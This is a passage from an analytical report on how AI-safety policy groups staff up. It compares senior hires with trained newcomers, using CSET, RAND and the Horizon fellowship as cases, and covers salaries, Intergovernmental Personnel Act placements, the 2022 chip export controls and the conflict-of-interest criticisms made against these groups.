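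The result changes if the group has to match what an AI company would pay. A senior hire who cost as much as Anthropic's Senate lobbyist would be better value than a trainee only in a window shorter than about 2.9 years. For someone on the salary of Anthropic's head of government relations, the window would have to be shorter than about two years. But an expensive lobbyist may well do more than 2.1 units of useful work a year.

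Current figures for lobbying firms are harder to find. In Roll Call's *Street Talk* (2009), the founder of a Republican lobbying firm said that a big Democratic hire cost $350,000 to $400,000 and that such hires all wanted half a million. Those figures are not adjusted for the seventeen years of inflation since. An anonymous contributor to the forum thread *So how much do lobbyists actually make?* put the total pay of an ordinary lobbyist at a large bank at $200,000 to $300,000. The contributor thought lobbyists with no special knowledge or connections were easy to find, so the high salaries at the top go to a fairly small group.

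### Competition for former officials

Demand for that group is strong. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) reports that lobbying and government affairs firms took in a record of more than $5 billion in 2025. AI companies are also hiring people who worked in the last Democratic administration and might return to power in the next one.

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior staff of the Biden administration who now work in the AI industry or sit on its boards. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. Sasha Baker, who served at the Defense Department and on the National Security Council, now works on national security policy at OpenAI. Joel Meyer, who helped set up the Department of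 Homeland Security's first AI task force, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, wants to keep these people out of senior posts in a future administration, so it has a reason to make the list long. Its definition of the AI industry includes investment firms, trade associations and consultancies with AI clients, but the 45 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would count under any definition. The list is good evidence that AI companies compete for former officials. It doesn't show what share of former officials the companies get, because the group didn't count people who took other jobs.

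Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* reviewed what 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy were doing, and found that most had gone to universities and think tanks and only some to industry. This and the tracker's finding can both be true, because the tracker covers officials from every part of government, including many who had never specialised in AI, while Pirate Wires covered people who had worked on AI and might care more about continuing to do so. Thirty-five people is a small pool for an organisation that wants former officials who already understand AI, but most of them had not gone to industry.

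Some former officials will also help without taking a full-time job. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) describes the American Innovation Policy Forum, which a former Federal Communications Commission official founded to shape the Democratic Party's plans for AI. Senior officials from the Obama and Biden administrations sit on a council that advises the forum and its fellows, and the fellows brief lawmakers. This arrangement could give juniors some of a veteran's knowledge for much less than a salary. But they would probably get less of the veteran's time, and a council member may be reluctant to use personal contacts for an organisation they only advise.

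### Too few, too expensive or overlooked

Senior people may seem scarce because too few exist, because they cost more than employers will pay, or because employers fail to recognise them. If too few exist, the field has to train more or do without. If they cost too much, a donor can fix the problem by funding higher salaries. If employers overlook them, organisations can change how they hire without new money.

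Plenty of people have long experience of government and policy. The law firms' hiring shows that many left federal jobs in 2025, and many of the experienced applicants in the interviews wanted to work on AI safety. Someone who runs a careers bootcamp with many accomplished mid-career participants was surprised to read that employers couldn't find such people, and offered to introduce some.

People who combine that experience with a good understanding of AI are much rarer. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a 2026 forum post, says that mid-career professionals lack knowledge of the field, young people lack skills, and skilled people who also care deeply about doing good are the hardest to find. Employers who insist on knowledge, skills and commitment will face a shortage. How long it lasts depends on whether a senior person can learn about AI in weeks, which is disputed,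 and on whether employers are right to screen for commitment before hiring.

Pay probably matters most when hiring people with valuable political contacts. Anthropic offered its Senate lobbyist about 75% more than the AI Policy Network offered its director of government affairs, and people who fit the first job would often fit the second. There is weaker evidence that pay is the main obstacle to filling operations and management posts. At least three of the applicants in the interviews had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter the field. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety salaries as often good by nonprofit standards, although people with this experience could earn more elsewhere.

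The interviews most directly support the idea that employers overlook people. Three organisations admitted they found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested whether candidates had attended certain events, taken part in certain programmes or learned the vocabulary. In eight accounts, experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning to assess their kind of work. But applicants can't tell from a rejection whether they were overlooked or weren't good enough, and nobody has followed up rejected candidates to see how they did elsewhere.

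Poor recognition at least partly explains why operations and management posts stay empty. Senior policy posts most likely stay empty because few people know both government and AI, and AI companies outbid nonprofits for the best connected of them. This second explanation is tentative because so little of the evidence comes from policy organisations.

If the window is short, employers should also be less willing to wait for the ideal candidate. Suppose an eight-month search would find someone as productive as the senior hire in the worked example, while a two-month search would find someone weaker. The weaker person would start six months earlier, so over three years they would do as much useful work if they were about 82% as productive. Over ten years they would have to be 95% as productive. The quicker hire would cost six more months of salary, and a very bad hire could do lasting damage,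 for instance by misleading a senator's staff, who might then stop trusting the whole organisation.

Organisations can hire faster, at least for junior posts. Americans for Responsible Innovation interviews policy analyst candidates four times and aims to finish within 45 days of the closing date. Some of MATS Research's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many people as a normal fellowship does. These trials would suit recent graduates better than former officials, who may not be able to leave a job for a month without knowing whether they will have another afterwards.

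## CSET and RAND: senior leaders with younger analysts

A donor can work around part of the shortage by paying a few senior people to run an institution and letting them hire younger analysts. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did this in January 2019, when it granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET is a think tank that studies how new technologies affect national security, starting with AI. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency. Matheny and some of his CSET colleagues had worked in the White House by October 2022, when the US government stopped American companies from selling their best AI chips to China.

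### Who worked at CSET

Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about Matheny in confidence, and they respected him and thought him well informed, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. He also sat on a commission on AI and national security that Congress had created in 2018. He seemed to share the funder's aims. He had worked for many years in global health, and Open Philanthropy found him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It believed nobody else combined these qualities to the same degree, so it was getting a senior hire without the usual doubt about commitment to the mission.

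Open Philanthropy also singled out seven members of the founding team:

| Person | Role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security; IARPA |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | Senior China science analyst at the CIA |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | National Security Council; 15 years as a federal appeals judge |
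| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Cyber policy at the Pentagon; Harvard |
| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Business research; consulting for government agencies |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Assistant teaching professor at Georgetown |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | AI policy analyst at Open Philanthropy; research in Beijing |

Five of these eight people, including Matheny, had held government posts. Open Philanthropy named them to justify a large grant, so it had little reason to mention less experienced staff.

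CSET paid early-career professionals to work there as research fellows, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. One research fellow, Saif Khan, had studied physics and had a background in intellectual property law, according to CSET. He wrote detailed reports on China's chip industry and on export controls, the rules about what companies may sell abroad. He argued that officials needed to understand both the regulations and the supply chains if they wanted controls to affect their intended targets without doing much harm to others.

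Training people for government was one of CSET's founding goals. By 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Former staff were working in Congress, at the White House science office and at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Murdick said the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term projects.

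Senior people in this kind of institution spend much of their time guiding others. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Jordan Schneider asked Matheny about the best mix of junior and senior staff. Matheny replied that many research areas need both, with mid-level people in between. Senior researchers cost more, so they usually spend less time on each project than juniors do. They often act as mentors, for example by pointing out that a project resembles an earlier one. Matheny was describing RAND, where he had moved by then, but the same arrangement would have suited CSET's mix of staff.

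In the worked example, a group could spend the money for one full-time senior person on a fifth of that person's time and two junior analysts. If the analysts can already do the job and the senior person only supervises, the team does about 7 units of work in three years, compared with 6.3 for the senior person working alone. If the analysts need a year of training first, the team does only about 4.2. So over three years, the arrangement works much better with juniors like Khan, who arrive with relevant knowledge.

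Open Philanthropy had warned that it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in March 2021, and Murdick succeeded him as director. That August, Open Philanthropy granted another $38.9 million, which, with $8 million added in January, brought its total support to about $102 million. It evidently thought CSET could manage without its founder. It must have helped that Murdick was also a former senior official and was already on the staff.

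### How the Intergovernmental Personnel Act works

Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, leading policymaking on technology and national security at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. During that time he recruited Buchanan, who was running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to do so, according to government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

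Congress passed this law in 1970, mainly to lend federal staff to state and local governments. According to *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), federal agencies began using it within about five years to borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. By 2022, borrowed staff made up about an eighth of the National Science Foundation's workforce.

The agency and the lending organisation sign a written agreement, and no central office has to approve it. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the guidance from the government's personnel office, sets out the main conditions:

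- The person must have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days in a career position, which excludes students.
- An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more.
- The person remains an employee of the lending organisation, and the agreement should let them return to the same job or a similar one.
- The agency can pay all, some or none of the costs.
- Federal ethics law applies, including a ban on taking part in matters in which the person or their organisation has a financial interest.
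- The person can lead a project and assign work, but can't carry out formal performance reviews or discipline federal employees.

In Buchanan's case, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

The law lets a think tank place staff in government without their having to start a civil service career or become political appointees. These conditions don't limit placements to senior people, but an agency has to want the person. Matheny had worked with Buchanan at CSET and was now in a position to ask for him. A younger expert could therefore benefit from a senior colleague's standing without spending decades building his own.

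The White House science office relied heavily on borrowed staff. Cui and colleagues cite a list of 32 assignments under the act that the office approved between January 2021 and August 2022. In 2020, under President Trump, the office had four people on such assignments. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers 19 months of approvals and the second counts people working there in a single year, but the office clearly used these assignments more while Matheny was in the White House.

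### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration announced rules on selling AI chips and chipmaking technology to China. Among other things, they blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips there. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the rules a landmark in US-China relations.

CSET's connection to the rules is partly documented. It had employed Khan to study chip supply chains and export controls. Matheny had led White House policy on technology and national security until four months before the announcement, and had brought in Buchanan. The Washington Examiner credits Buchanan with a role in restricting chip exports and quotes the news site Semafor, which called him "one of the key architects" of the policy.

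That is a journalist's judgement, and other officials have received similar credit. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, calls Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the controls. Tarun Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security when he spoke, a week before the announcement, at the event transcribed in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). Rules like these also need lawyers and licensing officials at the Commerce Department, whom the press rarely names.

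CSET's research may have changed the rules, and the government might not have adopted them without CSET's former staff, but both claims are inferences. They are fairly plausible for the details of the rules, because somebody had to work out which chips and machines mattered, and CSET had people who had studied this for years. They are weaker for the decision to impose controls at all, because the first Trump administration had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and Sullivan could have pursued a similar policy with other advisers. Without CSET, the controls would probably still have come, perhaps later or in a cruder form.

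The controls may also have been a mixed success by the standards of the original grant. In 2019, Open Philanthropy thought national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, and worried that pursuing it single-mindedly could make the risks from advanced AI much worse, for instance through an arms race. The controls were an attempt to keep China behind. They might reduce the danger if a secure lead gave American companies time to be careful, or increase it if they pushed both countries to move faster. The worked example counts 70% of a senior hire's output as serving the mission, but it is uncertain whether a policy like this helps the mission or harms it.

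### The time between hiring and influence

Matheny entered the White House about 26 months after Open Philanthropy funded CSET, and the chip controls came about 45 months after the grant. That happens to be almost exactly when the trainee overtakes the senior hire in the worked example, but the people who got furthest at CSET weren't trainees. Matheny had already led a government agency. Buchanan had published his first book, on cybersecurity and conflict between states, in 2017, at least five years before the controls.

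Other CSET staff had moved into government by 2021, less than three years after the launch. CSET didn't say how experienced they were, and a former CIA officer returning to government would be very different from a graduate starting in a congressional office. Their moves also don't show that they changed any policy. None of the officials publicly credited with the controls was a recent graduate in 2019.

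Buchanan is the closest case to the middle route between a senior official and a graduate. He had a specialism and an academic post but no long career in government, and he was working in the White House within about three years of joining CSET. If a group has three years to make a difference, someone like him could reach a position of influence in time, but might have only a few months left to use it. A recent graduate hired at the same time would probably still be writing reports for other people to use.

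### RAND's centre and its fellowship

Matheny became chief executive of the RAND Corporation in 2022. RAND, a policy research organisation dating from just after the Second World War, had nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue of more than $350 million when Schneider interviewed him a year later. Matheny couldn't staff it from scratch as he had staffed CSET. RAND's researchers largely choose their own projects, and the person who leads one project may work under a colleague on the next. Matheny said he had to be careful about changing this structure because changes would affect so many people and be hard to undo.

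Matheny did have some money to direct as he liked. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A further $2.5 million paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*). Matheny allocated a separate gift of $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*). In May 2025 he divided another $2.5 million among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and the research fund (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*).

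These gifts total $27 million, less than 3% of RAND's revenue over three years at the 2023 rate. They could fund a sizeable AI group but not redirect all of RAND's work towards catastrophic risk.

RAND's programme for newcomers, the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, was taking applications when Schneider spoke to Matheny in 2023. Fellows would spend about 80% of their time on research they chose themselves and 20% on analysis for policymakers. Matheny said they might deal directly with an assistant secretary of defence or state. RAND also hosted fellows from the Horizon Institute, which places people in government and think tanks. A fellowship at RAND gives a newcomer some of the access that would otherwise take years to build, although an official who meets a RAND fellow is presumably responding to RAND's reputation rather than the fellow's.

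RAND gained influence over AI policy quickly. In October 2023, about 15 months after Matheny arrived, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 required companies developing powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Cruz wrote that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting that section in particular, and that Matheny had openly admitted helping. As further evidence, Cruz noted that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of RAND's centre, had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. The overlap is weaker evidence than the admission, since other people were recommending some of the same measures.

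The new fellowship can't explain much of this, because RAND was still recruiting for it in the months before the order. A well-connected chief executive, a few established researchers and the reputation of a 75-year-old institution are a more likely explanation. On this timescale, RAND's example supports senior hires more than mixed staffing.

The influence didn't last. In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

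Not everyone at RAND shared Matheny's interest in catastrophic risk. In January 2024, Marek Posard, a military sociologist there, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor its opposite, a movement that wants to speed up technology, was "particularly helpful" for AI policy. He thought both reflected a small group's assumptions about the world, when there were already very real problems. But he said RAND depended on diversity of thought and wasn't set up for pushing an ideology, and he didn't describe any pressure to agree.

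His criticism is mild, and he was only one of hundreds of researchers, but it points to a difference between the two institutions. Matheny could choose people at CSET who cared about the same risks he did, whereas he inherited most of his colleagues at RAND, along with their expertise and priorities. An AI group inside a large institution can benefit from the institution's credibility, but it has to work alongside colleagues who think it is focused on the wrong problem.

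### Donors and conflicts of interest

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had begun asking about borrowed staff in July 2024, in letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation. The White House had announced that April that agencies had met the executive order's deadlines so far while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he suggested that agencies had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in people whose salaries came from technology billionaires. He named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and one of Open Philanthropy's main donors.

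The low number of hires is poor evidence for this. In his letter to the transportation secretary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz himself listed other ways agencies could have met the deadlines, such as pausing other projects or giving existing staff extra duties. His complaint about secrecy was stronger. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, so outsiders can't easily find out who has been assigned or who pays them.

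In September 2024, Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in the executive order. He pointed to RAND's money from Open Philanthropy and to Matheny's seat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic. Cruz was wrong that Matheny still held the seat, as VentureBeat had reported in January that he left the trust at the end of 2023. But Matheny would still have been a member when Biden signed the order, so the concern still applies.

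The Washington Examiner made a similar charge about CSET in April 2026. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding, and Moskovitz had also been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. That round raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Buchanan then worked on restricting chip exports, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

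The documents don't show that anyone at Open Philanthropy or Anthropic told Buchanan what to do. They also weaken the idea that a donor bought his time, since the government reimbursed Georgetown for his pay. Both men had joined CSET before Anthropic existed. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. A less direct worry is that someone who plans to return to an institution with one dominant funder has a reason not to upset that funder. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

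Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. Cui and colleagues, who think the act does far more good than harm, recommend that department heads approve certain assignments and that the government publish more about senior assignments. More openness would address Cruz's best argument and put very little burden on think tanks.

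The criticism does expose a weakness in how CSET's people reached government. They got there quickly because Matheny knew whom to recruit and one donor had paid for the institution where they met. These close ties also made it easy for opponents to describe the whole group as a single interest, and to attack its youngest fellows through their connection to its leader.

### How much depended on Matheny and the election

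Matheny led both CSET and RAND, so it's hard to separate the effect of mixed staffing from the effect of his leadership. He had government experience, technical knowledge, a wide network and a long-standing concern with catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy doubted that anyone else had the same combination. Another group could copy CSET's ratio of senior to junior staff without having anyone who could get a colleague into the White House.

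The 2020 election also mattered. If Trump had won, Matheny might have stayed at CSET, and Buchanan would have needed someone else to ask for him. Republicans, too, had shown interest in CSET's subject, and the White House, a Senate committee and conservative think tanks all cited its work. CSET would therefore still have had some influence, though citations seldom determine the wording of a regulation.

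Contacts with civil servants should survive a change of president better than others. Matheny told Schneider that most of RAND's questions come from civil servants, many of whom have worked on the same problems for 20 years and stay through every administration. These relationships may be less useful than a friend in the White House for starting a new policy, but a think tank can keep them longer. Think tanks also give former officials somewhere to work while their party is out of power, and juniors can learn from them there.

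Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* had presented him as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI plans. Such a reputation could make it harder for his junior staff to get jobs in a Republican administration, whatever their own politics.

CSET was also expensive. Its agreed funding for 2019 to 2025 was more than $100 million, or roughly $17 million a year, enough to keep dozens of analysts working on subjects that no client had asked about. This let Khan study chip supply chains before most officials knew they would need that research. A group with ten staff and three years to work couldn't cover as many subjects, so it would have to guess which one the government would want next.

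Even so, mixed staffing probably made CSET more effective than its senior people would have been alone. A handful of former officials couldn't have produced 120 reports in under three years, and CSET gave Matheny specialists to recruit once he was in government. The evidence is much stronger for pairing a senior leader with people who already had a specialism, like Buchanan and Khan, than for taking on graduates with no relevant knowledge. Those graduates may well have been useful at CSET, but little public evidence links them to the policies it is known for.

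## The Horizon fellowship: training newcomers and placing them in government

Remco Zwetsloot worked at CSET before he co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit. Horizon trains people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon doesn't require policy experience, so its record is the closest available test of whether newcomers can be useful within a few years.

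### From application to the first day at work

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for the fellows who will start work in 2027. The process takes most of a year:

1. Applicants answered written questions by 30 August 2026. Horizon also uses interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and it planned to make most offers by the end of November.
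2. From January to March 2027, fellows train part-time and online, so they can keep their existing jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.
3. In April and May, fellows choose which offices or think tanks to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most receive several offers.
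4. Fellows start full-time work, usually in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host organisation directs and supervises what they do.

The job lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else, and a second term is possible. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows Horizon to pay people who work inside the government. Buchanan went to the White House under the same law.

The training lasts about three months, as in the more optimistic version of the worked example. But roughly ten months pass between the application deadline and a summer start. The wait costs Horizon little, since it pays no salaries until fellows begin work, but it uses up much of the time available if AI timelines are short. Someone who decides to apply in December 2026 has missed the deadline for the 2027 group. If Horizon keeps the same calendar, that person will start in summer 2028, after OpenAI's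 target date for an automated AI researcher.

Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, a part-time online programme that offers mentoring, help with applications and grants of up to $100,000. It serves people at all career stages, including mid-career professionals who need money and contacts for a move into AI policy that might take three to 12 months, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

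### How experienced the fellows are

Many of Horizon's newcomers to policy already have work experience. A junior fellow typically has less than three years of full-time experience and no doctorate, and earns $78,000. A fellow has at least three years of relevant experience or a doctorate, and earns $130,000. In 2026 Horizon added senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years of experience, much of it in leadership, and earn $190,000 or more.

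Junior fellows in the 2027 group can work only at think tanks. The recent graduate in the example therefore couldn't use the fellowship to go straight into a Senate office, but someone with experience like Brian O'Neil's could. O'Neil worked at several biotechnology start-ups and then took a master's degree in biological threats, according to Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles*. His fellowship was to begin at a security think tank and continue in the executive branch.

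The programme has grown quickly. In October 2023 it was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows. By January 2026 more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements, and Horizon was preparing 35 more, its largest group so far, according to its job advert for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists with members of Congress, has placed 146 people since 2015, about 13 a year, according to Georgetown University's *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders*.

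Horizon said its growth was limited mainly by its own staff capacity, and it required only one or two years of work experience for the person it wanted to hire. Elsewhere in the field, the shortage is of senior people who can supervise juniors. Horizon mostly avoids this problem because senior congressional aides, agency managers and think tank researchers supervise its fellows. In effect, the fellowship is mixed staffing in which other organisations supply the senior people.

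Horizon has nevertheless started recruiting more experienced people. Its 2024 call, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, offered only entry-level and mid-career roles. In July 2026 it opened the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. Horizon wanted people who could contribute "from day one" and preferred those with a current or past security clearance, according to the call reproduced in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). It expected most applicants to have about two to six years of relevant experience and offered them $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Pay starts at $250,000 on a senior track, which is usually for people with 10 to 15 years of experience or more.

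So when Horizon wanted people in post quickly, it didn't rely on its ordinary training route. But it still expected to fill most of the places with people well short of senior level, and it was willing to pay them at least 30% more than an ordinary fellow.

In the main fellowship, a senior fellow's salary is about 1.5 times a fellow's. In the worked example, someone three years past training does about 1.5 units of useful work a year, allowing for the chance of leaving, while the senior hire does 2.1, or 1.4 times as much. On these figures, the two are roughly equal value for money from their first day, provided the fellow's earlier experience counts fully in government. If three years in a laboratory don't help there, and the fellow starts at the level of a newly trained person, the senior fellow is better value for about the first five years.

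### How soon fellows work on real policy

Horizon's early fellows were close to important decisions within about a year and a half of the programme's creation. By October 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Politico found at least two of the fellows in photographs from a closed meeting that September between senators and the heads of technology companies. Open Philanthropy had said fellows would help draft laws and explain technology to members of Congress.

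The offices described more modest work. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's spokesperson said the fellow there had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was concentrating on a biotechnology commission. A fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chipmaking and research, and the committee then hired the fellow full-time. Offices facing questions about who pays their staff have a reason to play down what those staff do, but a fellow's presence in an office is still weak evidence of influence.

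The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) gives later examples. One fellow supported work on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs those controls, and studied whether the controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined. Both received offers to stay in government after their fellowships. Both did policy work on a subject that matters to people worried about catastrophic risk, and neither job required a long career in Washington.

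The same article describes a possible effect on legislation. A Horizon fellow worked in Republican Senator Jim Banks's office while his staff and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Banks's office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write the GAIN AI Act. Banks could easily have introduced the same bill without a fellow, because many Republicans already favoured a hard line on chip sales to China.

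This record supports the claim that people with technical knowledge can do real legislative or agency work soon after a short training course. The fellows don't stand out as young or inexperienced in Congress, where legislative aides average about two years of service. It is still unknown whether the fellows changed what Congress or the agencies did.

There is also no good evidence yet that Horizon's alumni reach posts of authority within five years. The programme began in 2022, so even its earliest fellows have not had five years. Horizon says alumni have worked at places including the State Department, the Department of War and a national commission on biotechnology, but it doesn't give their ranks. The alumni whom Politico and the Washington Examiner described had staff jobs, where they could advise but not decide. A group that needs someone to make decisions in 2028 can't count on a person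 who enters the fellowship in 2027 to have that authority in time.

### What the placement figures can show

Horizon's headline figures are very good. Every fellow had found a placement by January 2026, and Horizon's later call put the rate at nearly 100%. More than 90% of alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge's earlier evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put that figure at 100%, when Horizon had placed just over 50 people.

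A high placement rate shows that offices are glad to have the fellows, but many offices would accept a competent full-time worker without having to pay a salary. An offer of a permanent job is better evidence because the employer has to spend its own money. The 90% figure is therefore more informative than the placement rate, although it combines government posts with other policy jobs, some of which may depend on the same donors as Horizon.

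Neither figure shows how many people work in policy because of Horizon. Horizon chooses applicants who have relevant knowledge, good references and enough interest in government to spend months applying, so many of them might have found a policy job anyway. If 60% would have done so, the fellowship would have added 30 percentage points, or about ten or eleven people in a group of 35. If 85% would have done so, it would have added only about two people. Nobody has published data on how similar applicants fared without a fellowship, which would settle the question.

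Horizon could estimate the fellowship's effect on careers by following applicants it narrowly rejected and comparing them with those it only just accepted. The groups would be small and some rejected applicants would join other programmes, but the comparison would be far better than none. Founders Pledge relied instead on interviews with several current and former fellows and with other people in policy. All the fellows it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. They may be right, but they had good reason to think well of a programme that had paid them and found them a job. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

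Getting a policy job also doesn't guarantee that a fellow will do useful work in it. Horizon describes its core aim as maximising the number of people who move into technology policy, and the alumni figures measure that directly. But a donor with a three-year window needs to know what those people achieve in their jobs. Someone who spends two years on farm technology in a congressional office would count as a success for Horizon but might do nothing about catastrophic risk.

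### The objections to Horizon's funding

Politico's 2023 article described the fellowship as part of a network that Open Philanthropy was using to push Washington to focus on AI's long-term dangers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared this would distract legislators from existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing powerful AI, an idea the network supported, would protect leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had given one of those companies, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in another, Anthropic.

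Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects their funders have an interest in. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobbying group using a nominally separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

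Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not test applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that financial interests did not motivate it or the groups it funded. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer contained the statement about catastrophic risks.

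The Washington Examiner repeated Stretton's criticism two years later and looked further into Horizon's funding. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The two largest gifts for 2024 in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list compiled from tax filings, were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage money for other donors, so the filings don't show which donors chose to give to Horizon. That makes Skaggs's point about disclosure harder to answer, even if none of the donors tries to influence a fellow.

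The article also contains some of the best evidence in Horizon's favour. Nine fellows had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. An anonymous person close to Horizon, who knew fellows socially, said their views on export controls and effective altruism varied widely and that some were sceptical of both. This testimony is weak evidence because the source is anonymous and friendly to Horizon, but some fellows have also published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and oppose heavy regulation. Horizon told the newspaper that its donors, too, spanned the political spectrum and that fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization".

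If this is accurate, it weakens the charge that the fellowship is a lobbying operation, but it also makes the fellowship a less direct way to prevent catastrophe. The worked example assumes that everything a trainee produces serves the group's mission, as long as the trainee stays. A Horizon fellow may disagree with the mission, and even one who agrees with it works for a senator or an agency head with other priorities. A donor who pays for such a programme is betting that better-informed officials will make safer decisions about AI, whatever their politics.

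### Whether youth or funding caused the backlash

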